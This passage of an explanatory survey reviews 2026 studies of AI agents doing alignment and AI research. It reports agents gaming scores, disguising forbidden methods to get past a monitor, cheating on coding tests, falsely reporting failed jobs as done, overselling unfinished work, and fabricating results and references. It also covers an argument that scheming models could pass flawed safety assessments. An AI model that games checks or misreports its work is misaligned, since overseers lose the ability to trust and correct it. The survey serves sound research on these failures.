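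Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison. The participating researchers submitted written proposals without seeing any results, while an agent could look at its score and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Some of those ideas might have needed only a small change that one test run would have revealed. The participants also may not have been the strongest researchers in the field.

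Anthropic's most striking figures are for deception, where agents closed 85% of the gap and humans 20%. The 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages all the human proposals. When Anthropic compares the best agent method with the best human one, it puts the agents' advantage at 20%. Both of those methods trained the model to keep to its own honest answer when a user puts pressure on it. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would not learn to contradict everything.

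The researchers' ideas didn't help the agents as starting points. Thirty runs that began from a human idea did about as well as thirty that didn't. All of them had access to a survey of published work compiled by other agents, so the result shows that one more expert idea added little, not that human research has little value. The result is harder to reconcile with the April study, in which different starting points made a large difference. In August, giving five agents five different human ideas widened the search for only about 20 methods and did not improve the outcome. The problem, the model and the literature survey had all changed between the studies, and any of these could explain the difference.

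#### Where the score and the goal came apart

A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. But the tests were short, so a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could be attributed to noise. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Anthropic's summary says the fixes work "without degrading capabilities", but the results support the narrower claim by Chen and colleagues that the check "rules out a collapse".

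Past a certain point, higher scores also brought little extra safety. Petri grades behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower grades safer. On deception, the untrained model got 7.5, a method ranked midway among the agents' methods got 5.4, and the top-ranked method got 5.7. On prompt injection, the grades were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. One possible reason is that the later methods increasingly fitted the benchmarks instead of the behaviour, but Chen and colleagues leave the question open because they audited only four methods for each of the two failures.

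In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But here the agent was trying to improve the Petri grade itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

Cheating appeared to be rarer than in April. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly for rerunning the same training in the hope of a lucky score, and none of the 39 became a reported result. The experimenters had closed some of the earlier loopholes by having agents submit a trained model instead of individual answers. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, though, and may have missed some cases.

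The agents produced more methods than people could check by hand, so models took over much of the inspection:

| | April study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| People chose | The problem, models, data and score | The failures, models, benchmarks and rules |
| People supplied | Older methods, tools and vague starting directions | Tools, a briefing and a time limit, plus ideas for some runs |
| Agents did | Ideas, experiments and analysis | Literature survey, ideas, training data and training |
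| People checked | Metric gaming, new tasks and the production trial | The benchmarks before use, and the human proposals |
| Models checked | How varied and complex the ideas were | The code of each method, signs of cheating, and behaviour in conversation |

The August agents also had to write a short paper on each method before training began. The text was then frozen, so an agent could not change its reasons to suit the result.

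### How a safety assessment can convince and still be wrong

Between the two studies, four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published an objection to the larger plan behind them, which is to let each generation of AI do more of the work of making the next one safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, reason roughly as follows:

1. Before a company deploys a new model, somebody has to estimate the chance that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a goal of its own.
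2. Nobody can safely measure this by letting the model loose and watching. The estimate has to rest on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and deciding what that evidence implies is a hard-to-check task.
3. People make consistent mistakes in such judgements. Agents that learn from human approval will pick up those mistakes, and the errors left in their work will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss.
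4. Many pieces of evidence can share the same error, because the agents share their training, the reviewers share biases and the papers share assumptions.
5. The assessment therefore looks strong, the company deploys the model, and the error comes to light only afterwards, when it may be too late to correct.

No agent has to intend any of this, and the fourth step doesn't require a mistake in any single paper. Suppose ten papers all clear a new model, and each had a 30% chance of clearing it even if it were dangerous. If those chances are independent, all ten would clear a dangerous model about six times in a million. Now suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrong theory would lead all ten to clear a dangerous model. The chance of that error is then at least 10%. An assessor who treats the papers as independent will be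 far too confident, even if the uncertainty stated in each paper is correct.

Human research also has shared errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in agents' work, partly because there will be much more of it, and partly because agents make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in a test's file name, revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. In the longer run, agents may also produce arguments that people can't follow.

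This argument is about future systems, and nobody has measured whether agents' research contains more undetected errors than comparable human research. Bowkis and colleagues cite failures in current models. On impossible coding tasks, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. They concede that many such errors are still easy to catch.

Chen and colleagues accept the objection but consider their own work comparatively safe from it, because they use a benchmark rather than a fallible person's judgement to decide whether a fix works. The benchmark does show whether the score went up. But deciding whether a better score on deception makes a deployed model safer still takes the kind of judgement described in the second step, and the Petri results show that one doesn't automatically follow from the other.

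Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to evaluate vaguer work. Bowkis and colleagues see a difficulty in any plan to train on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't, because nobody can see directly whether it has carried over. Even between tasks with known answers, the agents' best method fell from 0.94 on maths to 0.47 on coding.

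### Greenblatt on overselling

Ryan Greenblatt thinks that a milder form of the problem is already visible in everyday work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, he writes that models oversell what they have done, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. In his experience this happens mostly on large, difficult tasks that a program can't easily check. His evidence comes mainly from his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6:

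- He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can get on with other work while it waits. The model wrote new versions of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, and the model presented the leftovers as a matter of "backward compatibility".
- An agent ran a script to set up some new machines. The script printed errors and failed, and the agent reported that the job was done. When Greenblatt asked later, it knew that the script had failed.
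- Agents built a set of questions that each take several steps to answer, but the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. Asked to show him some examples, the model presented them neatly and mentioned no problem. Asked if it noticed any issues, it named the flaw at once.

Having a second agent review the work helped, but persuasive write-ups sometimes misled the reviewer too, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told it exactly what kind of cheating to look for. He estimates that prompts and reviews tailored to his worst cases solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

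These examples show that the failures happen, but not how often. Greenblatt gives no systematic count, and he notes that the way he uses agents makes trouble more likely, because he leaves them unsupervised for long runs at the edge of what the models can do. Some people had told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells less. For work as demanding for future models as his was for these, he estimated about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year and a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. He expects it to last longest on questions where human experts disagree.

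Greenblatt suspects the models' behaviour is a collection of habits that earned good grades in training, where the grader of a hard-to-check task often sees only how the work looks. He doesn't think the models are carrying out a plan to deceive. One reader replied that this understates the case, since everything he describes would follow if the models were doing their best to produce whatever training rewards. Another compared the behaviour to inventing answers, and suspected that extra training reduces models' willingness to admit ignorance faster than it improves their accuracy.

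A third reply worried that even if developers fixed overselling, a model might honestly try to solve a hard alignment problem and fail, with a solution that looks good to people and to the model itself. The reply argued that this lack of skill could be more dangerous than overselling, which is easier to notice because it also shows up on easy tasks. Another reader asked whether Greenblatt would find metric gaming in the first public attempt to automate alignment research. The reader expected a lot of it, along with real progress, and Wen and colleagues had found both.

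### Telling skill, training and supervision apart

When an agent hands in flawed work that looks finished, there are at least three possible explanations. It may have lacked the skill to do the task or to see the flaw. Its training may have rewarded work that looks good. Or the supervisor may have given it a vague brief or a weak test. These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Observation | Lack of skill | Training that rewards looking good | Poor supervision |
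|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the errors | Some make the result look worse | Most make it look better | They fall wherever the brief or test left a gap |
| A neutral question about flaws | The model can't find them | It names them at once | It finds them once it knows what counts as a flaw |
| The agent learns that an expert will check everything | Little changes | It reports more problems | Little changes if the brief stays vague |
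| A clearer brief and a better test | Most errors remain | Errors move to the parts nobody checks | Most errors disappear |

The earlier cases include a possible example of each: three models could not apply a standard physics convention, a model reported checks it had never made, and a test suite failed to catch the constant 0.27 because it covered only one setting.

Greenblatt's failed script is hard to blame on a lack of skill, because the agent could report the failure when he asked. Lack of skill is an even weaker explanation for some of the August monitor's findings. In 8 of the 39 flagged cases, the agent tried to get a forbidden method past the reviewer by disguising it, which required understanding the rule. It sometimes stated this aim in its written reasoning.

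Other observations are weaker than they seem. Errors that flatter the result can accumulate even when the agent isn't rewarded for looking good. An agent that keeps working until its tests pass will fix the mistakes that make a result look bad and leave the ones that make it look good, as human researchers also do. A model that names a flaw when asked may have looked for one only because of the question. When Greenblatt asked for a review of something that had no problem, the model repeatedly asked him where the issue was. Anyone who uses this test should therefore also ask the model the same question about sound work and count the false alarms.

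The explanations are compatible. In the April study, the agents pursued the score by any route that worked, which may come from training, but one of those routes was a scoring server, built by people, that leaked information about the hidden labels. Limiting submissions would not have been an easy fix. Wen and colleagues found that the agents rationed their submissions and still gamed the score, unless the limit was as strict as about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

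A controlled experiment could separate problems caused by training, supervision and lack of skill better than more anecdotes could. The experimenters would need research tasks whose answers they know but the agents don't, such as the finished projects that Bowkis and colleagues suggest, completed too recently to be in the models' training data. They could give the same model the same tasks with either a vague or a precise brief, and tell it either that an expert will verify every claim or that someone will skim the summary. Task difficulty then couldn't explain a difference between the groups. If the agent hides more problems when it expects only a skim, that points to training, and if the precise brief removes most of the errors, that points to supervision. Errors that appear in every group, and that the model can't find when asked, are probably due to a lack of skill.

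## Agents left alone with open research questions

Testing an agent on a real research question requires one that somebody has already worked through but nobody has published. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the central questions of two unpublished papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave an agent each question, left it to work for six days, and asked authors from the original papers to grade the result. They call this a shadow evaluation.

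### How a shadow evaluation works

Most tests of research agents use a fixed score, as Anthropic's two alignment studies did. These tests leave out much of what makes research hard, including choosing what to try and recognizing when an approach has failed. The usual alternative is to submit agent-written papers to a conference for blind peer review, but Kirgis and colleagues consider this a weak measure. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many cheaply produced papers and report only the acceptances.

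Someone who has spent months on a question is harder to impress. The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. One, by a team including David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute, is about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other, by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and colleagues, is about detecting distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables. Distribution shift means new data no longer resemble the old, as when the survey agency in the wage example began recording refusals as 99999.

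The authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running agents. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for graphics processors, and a virtual computer with internet access. It could also start other agents, called subagents, to do part of the work. One subagent served as a referee and saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

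People intervened three times, but not on the science. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw, and they added 24 hours to the original 120 because the agents had handed in papers that their own referee rated "Weak Reject". They also asked for a rewrite because the first versions were nearly unreadable.

### What came back

The original authors rejected both papers:

| | Personas | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
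| Overall (1 to 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Africa called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". Nguyen objected that the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

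The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments on rented processors, fetched reviews by email and typeset complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, the agent found the cause and fixed it. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle that needed a person. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and nine of the eleven who answered expected they would. The collaborators also gave the papers a median 30% chance of a weak accept or better.

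A few minor findings did interest the original authors. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, but the personas agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not.

The agents were also more honest than the earlier cases might suggest. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw logs and the code and found no sign that an agent had misrepresented its experiments to get a better score. In the personas run, the agent compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget, and reported that the result overturned its own headline claim. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. Opus 4.8 knew it was being evaluated, which may have improved its behaviour. One agent saved an access token in its code repository, which is a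 security risk.

### Five failure modes

The team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs and sorted the failures into five kinds. The first was poor judgement of what a publishable paper needs. The personas agent based its study on five traits it had picked by hand. The other agent used real datasets but mostly tested its detectors on artificial shifts it had introduced itself. A detector that misses those might still catch the shifts that occur in practice.

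The agents also responded to setbacks without much creativity. Their first hypotheses were good, and both reviewers recognized some that they had started with themselves. But when a small experiment went badly, the agents usually moved on to a less ambitious idea instead of designing a stronger test of the same one. Africa noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

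The agents were also weak at backtracking. The distribution-shift agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of starting again it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. It could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used subagents this way. The personas agent came closest to starting again during the 24-hour extension, when it spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed.

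Fourth, the agents used their time and money poorly. The personas agent set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own referee had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models estimate how long work takes based on how long it takes people, and don't account for an agent's ability to reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

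Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. NeurIPS allows nine pages, and both papers ran onto a tenth, which is enough to be rejected without review. Each agent had one paid review from refine.ink, the strongest of the three outside tools, but one agent never used its review. Both agents acknowledged the rules about exploration early on and later ignored them. Over six days, the software summarizes the conversation many times, and instructions can get lost each time.

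### Why the agents' reviews did not improve the papers

The referee subagents found many of the same faults as the experts. Africa wrote that the five main traits appeared hand-picked. The agent had also called them "hand-picked" in its final self-review, and added that they were the most favorable possible case. On the other paper, the agent wrote in its self-review that the failure of six statistics does not prove that no statistic could work, which was Nguyen's main objection. The referee subagents never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision.

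The papers stayed bad partly because the reviews listed fatal objections alongside many small ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. If a review lists twenty problems and one is that the data can't answer the question, an agent can fix the other nineteen and still have a paper that isn't worth publishing.

The agents could also answer a serious objection with little work by claiming less. If a referee says that the experiments don't support a general conclusion, the agent can run better experiments or add a caveat. Adding a caveat is honest and takes a minute, but after enough rounds of this, a paper contains little that readers want to know, even if few of its statements are false.

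The grades were too high. Most self-reviews gave a grade of "Weak Reject", which suggests that a paper needs a bit more work, but the experts thought both papers were far below the standard. The outside tools gave conflicting verdicts, and the most lenient, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports and gave it too much weight.

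An accurate verdict might not have been enough either. A referee that sees only a finished paper will seldom supply a missing idea, and it took one to end the 33 stalled sessions of CLAX-PT. The design of the shadow evaluation also contributed, because the agents had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had failed to answer the question.

Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility of using AI reviews to train better research agents, since the reviews correctly rejected two bad papers. But a reviewer that rejects every paper would have done the same.

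### How much two papers can show

Two papers are a very small sample, and grading each one took experts days, so enlarging the sample would take a lot of expert time. The reviewers were coauthors of the evaluation, knew that a machine had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. One member of the evaluation's core team, Stephan Rabanser, is also an author of the original distribution-shift paper. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. However, the agents' own referees raised many of the same objections as the experts, so those objections can't have come from hostility to machines.

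The surrounding software may also have held the model back. A conflict between OpenClaw and Claude's reasoning format crashed the sessions, and the agent lost some of its context with each reset. There were 14 resets in one run and five in the other, but the two papers were about equally bad, which suggests that the resets were not the main problem.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the distribution-shift project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, using an outer loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left. The experiments were again too small and the paper made no new contribution, but this time the agent found and used a dataset with a real shift. In a reversal of the earlier budget failure, GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out hypotheses and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. So how an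 agent wastes its budget seems to depend on the model and the software around it, but both setups produced weak experiments. The repeat covered only one question and changed the model and the software together, so it can't separate their effects.

A reader raised a similar objection to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology by two of the study's leaders. The reader argued that keeping to long-term goals, budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough all depend partly on the software, so better software might fix some of the failures without a better model. Two-thirds of the surveyed collaborators also thought the software might explain a failed run. The team had tried to improve the software by giving Claude Fable 5 the logs of earlier pilot runs. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of the changes seemed to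 address the basic problems.

The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had locked themselves into an early conclusion. The difference matters because a fresh subagent might help if the agents were locked in, but would do little for a lack of creativity.

The result is also specific to mid-2026 models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a survey from September, notes that tests like this one used older models than most of the work it covers. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 as a researcher, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan further evaluations with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. More reasoning had already helped once, since pilot runs of Opus 4.8 without it produced papers too poor to send to the experts. But some of these failures have persisted from one generation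 of models to the next. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, three of four research ideas failed, and the causes it lists include fading memory and poor scientific taste.

If the pattern holds, it limits how much agents can speed up research. Suppose engineering takes 60% of a project's time and agents do it a hundred times faster. The project then takes 40.6% of its original time, so it is only about 2.5 times faster overall. The essay makes this argument in general terms and cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the total speed-up.

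### 117 papers, judged three ways

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (May 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three agents write 117 papers, three per agent in each of 13 areas of computer science. The agents were Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code running K2.5. For each paper, the agent started with only the name of a field and chose its own question. The papers cost about $9 each.

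The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had been lenient in the shadow evaluations, scored every paper without access to the code. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues had it score 200 human submissions to the AI conference ICLR. The accepted ones averaged 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34, so Claude Code's papers seemed about as good as a typical human submission.

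The review tool that the agents in the shadow evaluations relied on separated accepted from rejected papers by an average of only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for the conference's own reviewers. When the team read the tool's reviews and labelled each one as an acceptance or a rejection, it had accepted 76% of the papers that the conference accepted and 52% of those that the conference rejected. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so of every 100, the tool would approve about 24 of the 32 that the conference would accept and 35 of the other 68. A paper the tool approves therefore has a 41% chance of being one that the conference would accept, compared with 32% for a paper picked at random.

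Next, the three agents reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs, and every agent's average score fell, Claude Code's by 0.85 points and Codex's by 0.42. Last, two of the human researchers inspected each paper and its files. They concentrated on integrity because they could check whether a number in the paper matched the logs, whereas novelty is a matter of opinion.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
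|---|---|---|---|
| Paper contradicts its own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fabricated or faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too small for the question | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Codex was the most careful, partly because it often presented its work as a pilot study and promised little. More computing power didn't help. On faster hardware, Codex's average score in the reviews with code fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

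Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top venue. This is their own judgment, and no specialist spent days on each paper, as specialists did in the shadow evaluations. The fabrication rates are firmer evidence than this judgment. They also show that other agents can't be assumed to be as honest as Opus 4.8 was in the shadow evaluations, especially where no second agent is instructed to check the results.

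### The alphaXiv experiment

From 19 August to 12 November 2026, the preprint platform alphaXiv let agents publish, criticize and correct each other's work. Over the twelve weeks, 936 agents produced 936 studies with code and data. Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors published the results on 19 November in *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Torres (2026) summarizes in *No. 036*.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. The people in the laboratories chose the topics, hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code, debug or edit. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments trained or tested small language models, so other agents could check a result by running the code. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents made a total of 32 public corrections to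 their own claims before publication.

The agents also founded a journal whose reviewers reran experiments. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that rerunning the code to check important criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. The article doesn't make clear whether the papers or their critics had been wrong. On either reading, only about half of the serious criticisms held up, and reviewers had to run the code to find out which ones.

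Two AI judges then compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints, without knowing which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* gives the average scores out of 10:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

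The agents scored about two points higher on the first two measures and less than half a point lower on the other two, so their papers had the higher average, 8.1 to 7.3. But people still had to sort through the papers to find results that deserved attention, because the agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. The amount of human help is also uncertain, since the laboratories reported it themselves.

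### Why AI judges and expert authors disagree

The two experts in the shadow evaluations had the opposite impression. Both scored originality a point higher than quality, and both objected most strongly to the experiments. Some of the contrast may be accidental, since the papers, subjects and scales were different, but there are also good reasons to expect it.

"Rigour" can mean repeated runs, comparisons and careful wording, which a judge can see by reading the paper and which agents supply in quantity. It can also mean what an expert looks for, an experiment that could have answered the question at all. If a paper reports only that six statistics failed on artificial shifts, its claims match its evidence, but Nguyen learns very little from it about whether a detector is possible. Zhang and colleagues saw a related difference when their AI reviewers gave papers credit for being honest about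 negative results, which human reviewers would not have counted as a strength.

Presentation can also raise a score. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, a paper from November 2026, cites work in which changes of style alone altered AI review scores. It also cites an attack called BadScientist, in which agents wrote papers about experiments that nobody had run, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Access to the code makes such fabrications much easier to catch, as the alphaXiv journal and the study of 117 papers both found, but it doesn't help a judge decide whether the question was worth asking.

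The agents on alphaXiv also had more freedom than those in the shadow evaluations. People set the general topic, but an agent could pick a question that it knew how to answer and drop one that was going badly. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to work on a fixed question that had taken specialists months. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let a coding agent choose its own question in five runs and reported all five. Each run was done on a laptop with no research input from people and produced a complete paper whose results other researchers could recompute. AI reviewers that read only the papers placed them at or near workshop level, a lower standard than a main conference. A person still had a large influence on the choice of question. During development, changing the one or two sentences that set the research area coincided with big shifts in what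 the agent chose to study.

Finally, AI judges may share the agents' tastes and blind spots, and hiding the author's name doesn't prevent this. Schwartz's three models, for example, all had the same blind spot about a standard convention in physics.

A direct test would be to give the same papers to both kinds of judge. Specialists could grade a random sample of the 202 alphaXiv papers, with each specialist taking papers on questions they have worked on. The alphaXiv judges could score the two papers from the shadow evaluations alongside the human originals. If the alphaXiv judges preferred the agents' versions, their rigour scores would be measuring something other than what Africa and Nguyen were looking for.

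## Success rates by type of task inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The shadow evaluations covered only two papers. An AI company has far more evidence, because it keeps records of the work its own researchers give agents every day, though most of these tasks are much smaller than a paper. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures from such records in the autumn of 2026.

The companies reported all of these figures themselves, and each decided what to count and what to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

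### OpenAI's figures

The most detailed numbers come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report of 18 November subtitled *The jagged frontier*. Its main measure is the autonomous success rate, the share of tasks that agents complete acceptably without intervention. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would need:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
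| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the shorter tasks and nearly two-thirds of the longer ones.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) describes these tasks as delegated, so the success rates don't apply to all research at OpenAI. If researchers delegate 40 of every 100 tasks, a success rate of 46% means that agents complete about 18 of the 100.

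The rates also depend heavily on the type of task. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls models "jagged" when they match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. OpenAI's report highlights three rates by task type. Two technology sites give more figures from the report: iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and TechRadar, in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

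| Type of task | Success rate | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | OpenAI |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | iXBT |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% | TechRadar |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% | TechRadar |
| Research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% | TechRadar |
| Launching training runs | 35% | OpenAI |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% | iXBT |
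| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% | OpenAI |

Inference and serving code runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users. The broad categories cover August to October and may include some of the narrower tasks.

Epoch AI's division of AI research puts both launching and monitoring a training run in the "run" phase. A team that delegated equal numbers of each would have a combined success rate of 57%. That is lower than the rate for monitoring alone and much higher than the rate for launching alone, so a team deciding what to delegate needs the separate rates.

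Even the 79% for monitoring is hard to interpret without knowing how often faults occur. Suppose 10 of every 100 training runs develop a fault. An agent that always reports that the run is fine will be right 90 times and miss every fault. A team deciding whether to rely on a monitor needs to know what share of the faults it catches and how often it raises a false alarm, and a single success rate can't show both.

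Agents did better at analysis and communication than at building infrastructure, whereas in the shadow evaluations they did well at engineering and failed at judgement. The tasks were probably different in kind. A researcher who asks an agent to compare last night's two training runs has already decided what is worth comparing, and the agents in the shadow evaluations made such decisions badly. Mistakes may also be harder to notice in a summary than in code, which often crashes when it is wrong. If so, analysis and communication had higher success rates partly because fewer of their mistakes were caught.

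### How OpenAI judged success

The November report builds on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), which explains how the company produced its success rates for January to July. OpenAI used an agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to label the outcomes of other agents' work. The rates cover only tasks for which OpenAI could find a "ground truth outcome", and exclude those the classifier marked as uncertain. OpenAI also dropped any point on the graph with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

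Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the result a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, and the outcome is clear for 60 of them, of which 30 succeeded. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30%, if the other 40 all failed, to 70%, if they all succeeded. Hard-to-check tasks are the most likely to have unclear outcomes. The published rate is therefore least informative about these tasks, on which Greenblatt found that models oversell their work.

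The classifier can also mislabel failed tasks as successes, and the share of failures it mislabels is its missed-error rate. If it recognized every real success but also labeled one failure in five as a success, a true success rate of 32.5% would appear as 46%. A constant missed-error rate would inflate the published success rate every month, but slightly understate the improvement over time. If agents got better at making failed work look finished, the missed-error rate would rise, and so would the published success rate.

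OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its usage data cover most, but not all, of the tools people use. Nobody timed a person doing the same tasks, so the hours a person would need are estimates, and an overestimate could place a one-hour task among those that take two to four hours.

#### How often people stepped in

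In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the same report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

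The September success rates therefore include tasks that people helped with, while the November rates cover only agents working on their own. If agents succeed at 30 of 100 long tasks, and more than half of those successes needed human intervention, the agents completed at most 14 alone. Someone planning a week's work could use either number, depending on whether a person will be available to help.

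A count of interventions doesn't measure how much help people gave. A single intervention may be five seconds spent telling an agent which folder to use or an hour spent explaining why its experiment can't answer the question.

### Better models or easier tasks

According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that part of the rise from March to October may come from changes in what researchers chose to delegate. A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 30% of coding tasks, and neither rate changes between spring and autumn:

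| | Success rate | Share of tasks in spring | Share of tasks in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Coding | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Total success rate | | 55% | 65% |

The overall success rate in spring is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. In autumn it is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%. The rate rises by ten points even though the model hasn't improved, because people have learned which tasks the agent is good at and give it more of them. This is useful learning, but it is no reason to trust the agent with a coding task it would have failed in the spring.

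The September report contains weak evidence that something like this happened at OpenAI. In January, agents used most of their tokens to write research and infrastructure code. By August, token use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, the two types of task with the highest success rates in November. However, token use is only a rough guide to the number of tasks, since one long coding job can use more tokens than many short questions.

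The mix can also shift in the other direction. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time. If the rates in the example had improved to 85% and 40% but coding had grown to 70% of the tasks, the total would have fallen from 55% to 53.5%, even though the agent had improved at both types of task.

OpenAI groups tasks by how long they would take a human, so many five-minute questions can't raise the success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks. But a two-hour monitoring task and a two-hour coding task are still in the same group, so a change in the mix of the two can change the group's success rate.

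A change in the mix of task types probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The lowest rate in OpenAI's published breakdown is 25%, for inference and serving code. If the autumn rates had already applied in March, no mix of these types could have produced an overall rate as low as 23%. This is not conclusive, because the rates by type may include shorter and easier tasks, and there may be other types with lower rates. But it suggests agents improved on at least some types of work.

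To separate the two effects, OpenAI could publish the rate for each type of task in both months and calculate the October total using the March mix. In the example, this gives 55% for both months, which correctly shows no improvement. Even then, the rate for coding could rise because researchers have learned which coding tasks to delegate.

### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also interviewed researchers about where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers credited people with every idea they identified as central, and said AI models had helped implement those ideas.

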